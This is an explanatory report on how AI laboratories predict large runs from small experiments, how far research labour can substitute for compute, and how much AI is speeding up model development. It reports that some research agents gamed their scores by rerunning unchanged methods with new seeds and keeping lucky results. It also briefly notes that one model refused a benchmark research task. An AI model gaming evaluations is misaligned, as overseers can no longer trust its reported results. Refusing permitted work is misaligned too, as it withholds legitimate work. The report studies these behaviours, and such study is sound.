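Developers therefore train a series of models of increasing size and extend the curve through their results. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter. A fixed rule set the batch size and learning rate for each size, so that no model would do badly just because its settings didn't suit it.

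They predicted test scores in two steps. They first fitted the usual scaling law, L = AC^−α + E, to the smaller models. Then they fitted a second curve that turns loss into accuracy:

Accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

With k negative, this is an S-shaped curve that rises from b, roughly the score from guessing, towards a + b as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint. When the team fitted both curves to models of every size below 1 billion parameters, the average error in predicted accuracy at 1 billion was 3.1 points. Using separate terms for parameters and tokens in the first step raised the error to 65.4 points, probably because every model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the fit couldn't separate the two effects.

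Loss is easier to predict than test scores, even when the full-scale run uses far more compute than the experiments. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. But the paper also warns that researchers can't tell from small models alone whether such a prediction will hold for a new recipe, so they have to check it with larger runs.

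### Carrying settings over to a larger model

A comparison across sizes is fair only if every model has suitable settings, and tuning a large model directly takes too much compute. With hyperparameter transfer, researchers tune a small model and calculate the large model's settings from the result. The best-known method is muP (maximal update parametrisation), which Yang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. With muP, each training step changes the signals inside the network by the same amount, however wide the layers are.

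Each unit in a layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An optimiser such as AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. One step therefore changes the sum by about η × n × the typical size of an input. In a layer four times as wide, the same learning rate would change the sum four times as much and could make training unstable. Dividing the rate by four cancels the effect. Similarly, if the width grows 16-fold, from 256 to 4,096, a rate of 0.004 becomes 0.00025. The method also adjusts the starting weights and the output layer.

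The K2 Team's rule from its own small tests agrees with this. The rule makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the learning rate is also inversely proportional to the width.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model. But the theory behind this transfer covers only changes in width. The best learning rate can also depend on depth, batch size and the length of training, and it transfers across these only in some cases. Regularisation settings don't transfer well, because the right amount depends on how much data the model has for its size.

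Reinforcement learning has similar problems. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked five combinations of settings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and again on one with 7 billion. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, though a random ranking of five items would match that well about 4% of the time. Some learning rates above 0.000005 looked promising on the small model but made the large one overfit, meaning it learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

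### How often do small models pick the right data?

Magnusson and colleagues also tested whether small models lead to the right decision, which matters more to a developer than an exact prediction. They used about 820,000 chip-hours to train 1,050 models, covering all 14 sizes on each of 25 text collections. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that scored higher with a small model also did so with a 1-billion-parameter model.

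Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which collection would do better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. By C = 6ND, each of these small runs took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Accuracy rose steadily with more compute. For the same total compute, extending fitted curves from several sizes was no better than ranking the collections at one size, although only the curves can be used to predict when one collection will overtake another. The team often saw curves cross but couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise. For some collections, scores at 1 billion parameters varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

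An accuracy of 80% is enough to discard poor collections, but similar ones can still be ranked wrongly. The largest models in this study were also small. Microsoft AI's pretraining run used nearly 9,000 times as much compute as training one of them, so the study can't show how often the winners would change again before that scale.

The training settings used for small models can also change which dataset performs better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version with more near-duplicates removed. DCLM performed better at one learning rate, and the other version performed better at a slightly higher one. Researchers usually use the same settings for every dataset to keep the comparison fair, but a developer will later tune the large model's settings for the chosen dataset.

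Their explanation starts from a single training step. If g is the gradient on the training text, v the gradient on the held-out text, and H describes how the held-out loss curves, the step changes the held-out loss by about

−η(v · g) + (η²/2)(gᵀHg).

Suppose v · g is 1.0 for collection A and 0.9 for collection B, while gᵀHg is 4 for A and 2 for B. When η is 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B lowers it by 0.0089. When η is 0.2, A lowers the loss by 0.12 and B lowers it by 0.14, so B is now the better collection.

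Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxies with a tiny learning rate, at which the first term dominates. They ranked 23 ways of preparing data on the 125-million-parameter proxy and again on a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each one. Cutting the proxy's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised the correlation between the two rankings to over 0.95. The change adds no compute to a test, but they tried it only on target models of up to 1 billion parameters, and their proof covers a much simpler type of model.

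### Why are mathematics and code harder to predict?

A small model solves so few hard problems that its score contains little information. If one model solves 1.0% of 1,000 problems and another solves 1.3%, the difference could easily be due to chance, because each score has a sampling error of more than 0.3 points. Even when a model never gets the answer right, the probability it assigns to the correct answer can still rise measurably.

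When Magnusson and colleagues used that probability as the small model's score, their predictions for two programming tests improved from little better than chance to about 80% correct. On two mathematics tests, predictions stayed close to chance with either score. They rose above 80% only when the team also judged the large models by probability, which isn't what a user cares about. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) treats the main problem as finding the small-model score that best tracks the large model's results on the real test.

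Li and colleagues, who merged models to compare data mixtures, also measured how well ordinary proxies rank mixtures after different amounts of training. The table gives the correlation between each proxy ranking and the ranking from models trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Tokens per proxy | All mixtures, average of all skills | All mixtures, mathematics | Best quarter, average of all skills | Best quarter, mathematics |
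|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4 billion | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 12 billion | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Even the shortest runs ranked the full set of mixtures well for mathematics, probably because a mixture with much more mathematical text is easy to recognise. But they did not reliably rank the best quarter, which are the mixtures a developer would be choosing between. The correlation in that group was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 24 mixtures. Across the full set, the shortest runs did worse on general language tests than on mathematics, with a correlation of only 0.12. Short runs can therefore mislead even on easy skills when the mixtures differ little in their effect on those skills.

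### Training an agent to extrapolate

Experienced researchers learn how good settings change with scale, and an agent may be able to learn this too. *AutoLLMResearch* trained small language models to choose settings for experiments that need a lot of compute after seeing the results of experiments that need less. Running the experiments during training would have taken far too much compute, so the team built a lookup table from runs that had already taken over a million chip-hours. When the agent proposes a setting, the table returns the recorded result within a second.

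| Task | Cheaper experiments, for training | More expensive experiments, for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Models with 22–24 layers | Models with 34–36 layers |
| Pretraining learning rate and batch size | 2–8 billion tokens | 20–100 billion tokens |
| Reinforcement-learning settings | Sets of 256 multiple-choice questions | Sets of 768 or 1,536 mathematics problems |
| Data mixture for fine-tuning | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |

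The agent could try one to five settings per test. Regret measured how far its best choice fell short of the best available one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst. An untrained Qwen3-4B model had an average regret of 0.247. Training it to imitate successful searches lowered this to 0.144, and adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.035. In one pretraining test, the untrained model chose the highest available learning rate, 0.0055, reasoning that more tokens call for a higher rate. The trained agent also took the number of parameters into account and chose 0.00195, which gave a 0.67% better result.

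The trained agent also beat a method that simply reused the best settings from experiments that used less compute, so it had learned something about how the best settings change as compute increases. But when the team trained it only on experiments whose best setting was the worst one in the test, its choices became less reliable. By the estimate C = 6ND, the pretraining tests used only about 3 to 12 times as much compute as the largest training experiment, while Microsoft AI's pretraining run used nearly 50,000 times as much as the largest test. Some of the architecture results also came from a statistical model instead of real training runs.

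### A result that didn't carry over

The clearest documented failure comes from a research project at Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find better ways of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

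(strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

If a weak model scores 60% and a strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a new method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 75% of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

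Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the team tried the agents' ideas on other tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The team also tested one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system and chat data. Accuracy improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

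Scale may not have been the main cause. The method relied on the strong model having clear preferences between answers before any training, but those preferences were too weak on the production data to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped. According to Anthropic's summary, the team tested the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes testing one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting. The method that recovered 97% was apparently never tested in production.

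Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, including some from a different model family. One likely reason is that each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their gains didn't generalise.

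In another test, the same team avoided the problem of transfer by letting Claude Sonnet 5 experiment directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. This was practical because the best set had only about 2,400 examples, but a developer can't test 50 pretraining recipes at full size this way.

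### How much of the best result is luck?

A gain may disappear even without a change in scale, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck, as in AutoData's search. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, and noise gives the measured efficiency gains a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best change will typically appear to give a gain of about 6.5%, and about six changes will exceed Reflection's 5% threshold. With 10,000 such changes, the best would typically appear to give a gain of about 7.7%.

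If the agent also tests ten changes that each bring a real gain of 5%, about half of them will measure above 5%. The agent then has roughly eleven apparent winners, more than half of them useless. Running each winner four more times with new seeds and averaging the results halves the noise to 1 point. If the agent keeps only the changes that average at least 2.5% in the new runs, each useless change has a 0.6% chance of surviving and each real one a 99.4% chance. The agent has to leave the first measurement out of the average, because it selected the change for that lucky result.

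Agents can also exploit luck deliberately. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues also note that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, which affects their comparison with human researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas.

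### What does a confirming run cost?

Repeating small runs removes most of the luck and takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether a gain holds at a larger size. If the agent tested its 1,010 changes on the 150-million-parameter models from *DataDecide*, each run would take about 9 hours on an H100 at the rate implied by *DataComp-LM*, and the whole search would take about 9,200 chip-hours. The 44 repeat runs would add only about 400 chip-hours.

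Testing the five surviving changes and the baseline at the next model size, 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, would take 18 runs of about 470 chip-hours, or about 8,500 chip-hours in total. That is almost as much compute as searching through a thousand changes, and it would cost about $25,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

The costs then rise quickly. One run of Microsoft AI's 6.1-billion-parameter ladder model would take about 15,000 chip-hours, or $45,000, more than the entire search. A run the size of the company's full pretraining would take about 4 million chip-hours, or $12 million. Developers can save compute by testing several promising changes together in one large run, but if the result is disappointing, they won't know which change was responsible.

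## How far can research effort replace compute for experiments?

Extra research effort can replace some experimental compute, but nobody yet knows how much at the scale of a leading laboratory. Data on how four companies divided their spending support opposite answers, depending on whether experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful. The evidence is better for small experiments. On tasks that need only one chip, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the compute.

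### What laboratories use their compute for

Final training runs take only a small share of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to other work, and the ratios are similar at Chinese laboratories and for Olmo 3. If final runs take a tenth of the total, doing them with half the compute would free 5% of the total, while doing all the other work with half the compute would free 45%.

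Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, the amount the company reportedly spent on training models. It inferred that running models for customers cost about $2.7 billion, based on reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue for costs.

Companies are also increasing their compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. When a company's compute and its use of AI grow together, it is hard to tell which made research faster. This problem also affects METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

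Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on how the company divided its research compute during one week in July. AI-driven work took about 12% of the compute for AI research and development, and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither figure is a share of Anthropic's total compute. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute is a poor measure of the effort, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家.

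Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic tracks these shares partly because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research. One possible use of this tracking is to limit the share of compute available to AI research agents. Such a limit would slow research a lot unless agents can make up for lost experiments with more thought.

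### A formula for the trade-off

Tom Davidson told an audience at Anthropic in September 2023 that software progress might speed up tenfold once AI could fully automate AI research, unless bottlenecks prevented it. Experimental compute is one possible bottleneck. If a laboratory gets ten times as much research labour, from people or AI agents, but no more compute for experiments, the gain depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

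Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Imagine a company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the elasticity is the percentage by which the company raises its ratio of compute to labour. Two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula with this property is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function:

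R = [aL^p + (1 − a)E^p]^(1/p), with elasticity 1/(1 − p).

R is the pace of research, L is research labour and E is experimental compute. All three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters at the starting point.

When the elasticity is exactly 1, p is zero and the formula turns into a simpler one, called Cobb-Douglas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by Ryan Greenblatt:

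R = L^0.55 × E^0.45.

Ten times as much labour then makes research about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). Each further tenfold increase multiplies the speed by about 3.5 again, so the speed has no upper limit.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, p is −1. The same tenfold increase in labour then speeds up research by a factor of 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Adding more labour shrinks the first term in the bracket towards zero, but the second stays at 0.5 because compute hasn't changed, so research can never become more than twice as fast. With an elasticity near zero, the scarcer input limits the speed of research, and extra labour achieves almost nothing.

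The table adds two more cases and the reverse problem, where a laboratory loses half its experimental compute and tries to maintain its pace by adding labour. All rows except Cobb-Douglas use a weight of 0.5.

| Elasticity | Pace with 10x labour | Pace with 100x labour | Labour needed to offset losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | No amount is enough |
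| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5 | 12.6 | 1.8x |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 1.6x |

The formula simplifies real research in two ways. It keeps the elasticity constant, although a laboratory might easily manage with half its experiments but not with a hundredth of them. It also treats labour and compute as separate, although AI agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

### What company spending implies

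In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research effort and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more chips. Their 27 yearly observations are from 2014 to 2024, before AI did much research of its own.

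Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute halves in price relative to labour and a company responds by using four times as much compute per worker, the elasticity is 2, because 2² is 4. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, the elasticity is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu estimated this response by fitting the equation

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H the number of workers, w the wage, r the price of compute and σ the elasticity. Each company had its own constant. The result was an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

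They then changed what counts as compute. A laboratory that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, so they replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the frontier:

x × (research compute) / (training compute).

Here x is the factor by which testing at a smaller scale reduces the compute needed. If a test a thousandth the size of the final run is just as informative, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would mean that labour and experiments are nearly perfect complements.

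The same data can lead to both answers, as an invented example shows. Over a few years, wages stay the same, the price of a FLOP halves, final training runs grow tenfold, and a company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If we measure compute in FLOP, the company seems to be switching to an input that has become cheaper. But an experiment one-tenth the size of a final run now costs five times as much. If we measure compute in these experiments, the company is spending more and more on an input that has become more expensive, which suggests that the input has no good replacement.

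Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different parts of the data.

| Data | Elasticity, counting FLOP | Elasticity, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The evidence that research effort and compute are substitutes is weaker than the paper suggests when it describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. Calculating compute prices differently brought the estimated elasticity of substitution below 1, and the estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value for that period could easily be below 1 too.

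The data on research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other work as for final training runs that year, though the two sources may define research and training differently. The level of the ratio doesn't affect the estimated elasticity, but changes in the ratio over time would.

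Assuming a fixed ratio is a particular problem for the version with frontier experiments, because it makes the number of those experiments constant. The −0.10 estimate then mostly reflects how the number of workers varied with wages and compute prices. The worker counts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork.

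Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the high estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, so this check would probably have changed the result anyway. The spending data therefore can't show which version is right. The answer depends on whether laboratories can learn what they need from experiments that stay small while their final models grow.

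### Can laboratories learn more from less compute?

There are several ways to get more information from the same chips, and each has limits.

Smaller tests could save the most compute. If AI researchers became better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, x in Whitfill and Wu's formula would rise, and a laboratory could run more informative experiments without more chips. But it would still have to confirm the best options in larger runs, which can take nearly as much compute as the search that found them.

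Researchers can also save compute by choosing better experiments. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a researcher who raises that to one in 10 needs half as much compute per improvement. The forum comment *Research is exploration* objects that this skill, often called research taste, comes from running experiments. Researchers learn from results what tends to work, and their judgement becomes less reliable as the field moves into new territory. On this view, a laboratory that cuts its experiments will choose worse ones later. The comment also notes that people can learn from textbooks and other experts. AI agents could probably do more of this than people, since they can read the records of far more experiments.

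Careful agents could also waste fewer runs on bugs. If a fifth of experimental compute goes to runs ruined by mistakes, avoiding every mistake would increase useful compute by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Even the maximum gain is small, and it comes only once. Agents also make mistakes, and a mistake that doesn't crash the program may lead to a wrong conclusion instead of a wasted run.

Finally, a researcher can stop unpromising runs early. If half of all runs can stop after a tenth of their planned length, the average run uses 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 55%, of its planned compute, so the laboratory can start 1.8 times as many runs with the same compute. But short runs can rank good options wrongly, as they did with the best data mixtures in the tests by Li and colleagues, so early stopping works best for runs that are clearly failing.

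The savings also overlap. A researcher who chooses experiments well has fewer hopeless runs to stop, and one who already uses tiny models saves little compute by avoiding a bug.

### Measuring research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments compared with human experts. They wrote eight new tasks covering work such as selecting pretraining data, training and fine-tuning language models, and defending models against adversarial prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers. In an example they published but didn't use, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, to give a small model the lowest loss on clean text in all nine.

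Two agents split the work so that taste can be separated from programming skill. The Researcher, the model or person under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 and reports the score on a validation set. The Researcher then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total, and the final score comes from a separate test set whose scores the Researcher never sees.

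The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. The experts used the same Coder and had the same limits, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

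The compute multiplier here compares researchers instead of recipes. If the best expert reaches a score after 40 chip-hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Each of the 20 models made six attempts at each task. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so it needed roughly 17 chip-hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Its figure covers seven of the eight tasks because it refused one. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, and GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

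The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers vary greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's result.

The models' final scores have improved much more slowly. Their improvement over a weak starting solution, relative to the best expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. Scores usually rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score much sooner without getting far beyond it. The three-month doubling therefore describes how quickly models reach a known standard and overstates how fast their results are improving.

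### How did the models save compute?

The models mostly combined known methods well. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final solutions, and it found only components that already existed in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 72% combined published methods, 20% adjusted the settings of a known one, and 8% changed a method's structure. Both had only 40 chip-hours, so the test can't show who would invent more with a larger budget.

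The strongest experts were better at recognising noise. In their first experiment, they measured how much results varied between runs, and they later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped one early unless there was a bug. Models could therefore save more compute by adopting the habits of good human researchers.

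A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Random variation alone causes an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, and at the current pace, future models would close 90% of it around 2030.

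More thinking may also replace some experiments. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It began writing down numerical predictions and rules for stopping a run, and it searched the literature more widely. Its compute efficiency was 1.38 times as high as without this requirement, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no effect. The total cost rose by 53%.

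In tests this small, the extra thinking cost more than it saved. The 40 hours of chip time cost $100 at $2.50 an hour. An efficiency of 1.38 saves 28% of that, or $28, while the extra thinking cost roughly $140. But the cost of thinking about an experiment doesn't have to grow with the size of the experiment. If each run used a thousand chips, the same thinking would save $28,000. Extra research effort is therefore most worthwhile for large experiments, provided that it improves the choice of experiments as much at large scale as at small scale.

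### What a multiplier of 2.3 is worth

In the CES formula, choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more experimental compute (E), while agents that only write code faster add labour (L). With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times as much labour, raising E from 1 to 2.3 increases the pace of research from 1.8 to 3.7. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, the same change increases it from 3.5 to 5.2. Choosing better experiments therefore helps more if labour and compute are complements, which is also when extra labour helps least.

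A leading laboratory probably wouldn't get the full 2.3 multiplier. The multiplier compares researchers who run one experiment at a time on one chip, so it measures how much sooner they reach the same result on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half as many chips would do as well in the same time. Part of a good researcher's advantage comes from learning from each result before choosing the next experiment, and large laboratories have less chance to do this because they run many experiments in parallel.

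The tasks also have quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation scores on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked on the easier version with visible scores. Still, Opus 5.0 had to build its own measure of progress from public datasets it guessed would resemble the hidden test, and a laboratory that wants a generally useful model faces a similar problem.

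There are also reasons to expect more than 2.3. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune the agents, and a laboratory could spend 30 times as much on each agent run before it cost as much as an expert's. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, while an average expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

### Choosing the next step and the right problem

*TasteVal* tests choices within a fixed problem that comes with a score. Anthropic ran a test closer to everyday work, in which models suggested the next research step at 129 moments from real sessions. The model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Each figure has a sampling error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real.

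But Anthropic used only moments when the researcher had taken a detour, which gives the model a large advantage. Suppose a researcher and a model each make a good choice 80% of the time, independently of each other. When the researcher chooses badly, the model would still choose well 80% of the time, so it would look much better in those cases even though the two are equally good. A model that wins 64% of such cases could easily have worse judgment than the researcher overall. The grader was also a Claude model, and may favor suggestions that resemble its own.

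Models do less well when they have to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers' agreement with one another. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded, so a model with unusual but correct opinions would score low.

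How much this weakness matters is open to dispute. Anthropic argues that great ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says the pace of this work depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly it gets the results. If Anthropic is right, weak judgement about which problems to study will slow AI research less, but a shortage of compute for experiments will slow it more.

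## How much faster are AI laboratories improving their models because of AI?

After eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR judged that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Some larger figures, such as an eightfold rise in code per engineer, don't measure how fast models improve.

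| Quantity | Meaning | Figure for Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8x the 2024 level | Company records |
| Labour uplift | How many times more research work people get done with AI than without it | 4x in March 2026, perhaps 10x in November | Staff estimates for March, a calculation for November |
| Growth of compute multipliers | How fast better recipes cut the compute needed | 2x to 3x the earlier rate | A calculation from overall progress |
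| Overall capability growth | How fast scores on a benchmark index rise | 1.9x the earlier rate | Benchmark results |

The first two rows compare amounts of work, while the last two compare rates of growth. If better recipes used to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, doubling that rate would cut it by a factor of 3², or 9, a year.

### Eight times as much code

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged. In May 2026, it wrote more than 80% of the lines that went into production. That figure is probably a little low, because the company can't trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

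At Anthropic, code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose as Claude began to run code and work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would have been unlikely to assign someone to that job for four years, so the fixes didn't save four years of research labour. Review has also become a source of delay, since people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Still, METR argues in a separate note that an eightfold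 increase in code makes a labour uplift above 2x plausible.

### How reliable is the fourfold labour uplift?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

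"Four times as productive" can mean several things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt separates four of them:

- Serial uplift: AI helps as much as if everyone thought, wrote, coded and held meetings four times as fast.
- Parallel uplift: AI helps as much as a staff four times as large. This is worth less, because a larger staff must coordinate and some work can't be divided.
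- Speed on current work: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- Share of work: AI does three-quarters of it, by some count such as lines of code.

An invented example shows how the third can exceed the first. An engineer used to spend 40 hours a week on important work. With AI, that work takes 20 hours, and the engineer spends the other 20 on cleanup that would have taken 140 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 180 hours, or 4.5 times as long. But the important work is only twice as fast, and the cleanup may be worth little.

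Greenblatt guessed that the serial uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55x. He believed that employees who had thought about the question in detail would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. In its review of the report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found little evidence for this in the survey. The March poll probably had a larger sample, but it still relied on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI.

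Such guesses can be badly wrong. In METR's experiment with software developers in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. The developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). METR's staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in its later survey of AI use.

Measured speedups have since improved but remain uncertain. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with some of the same developers, AI reduced the time per task by about 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, AI reduced the time by 4%, and that interval also included zero. These figures probably understate the gain, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

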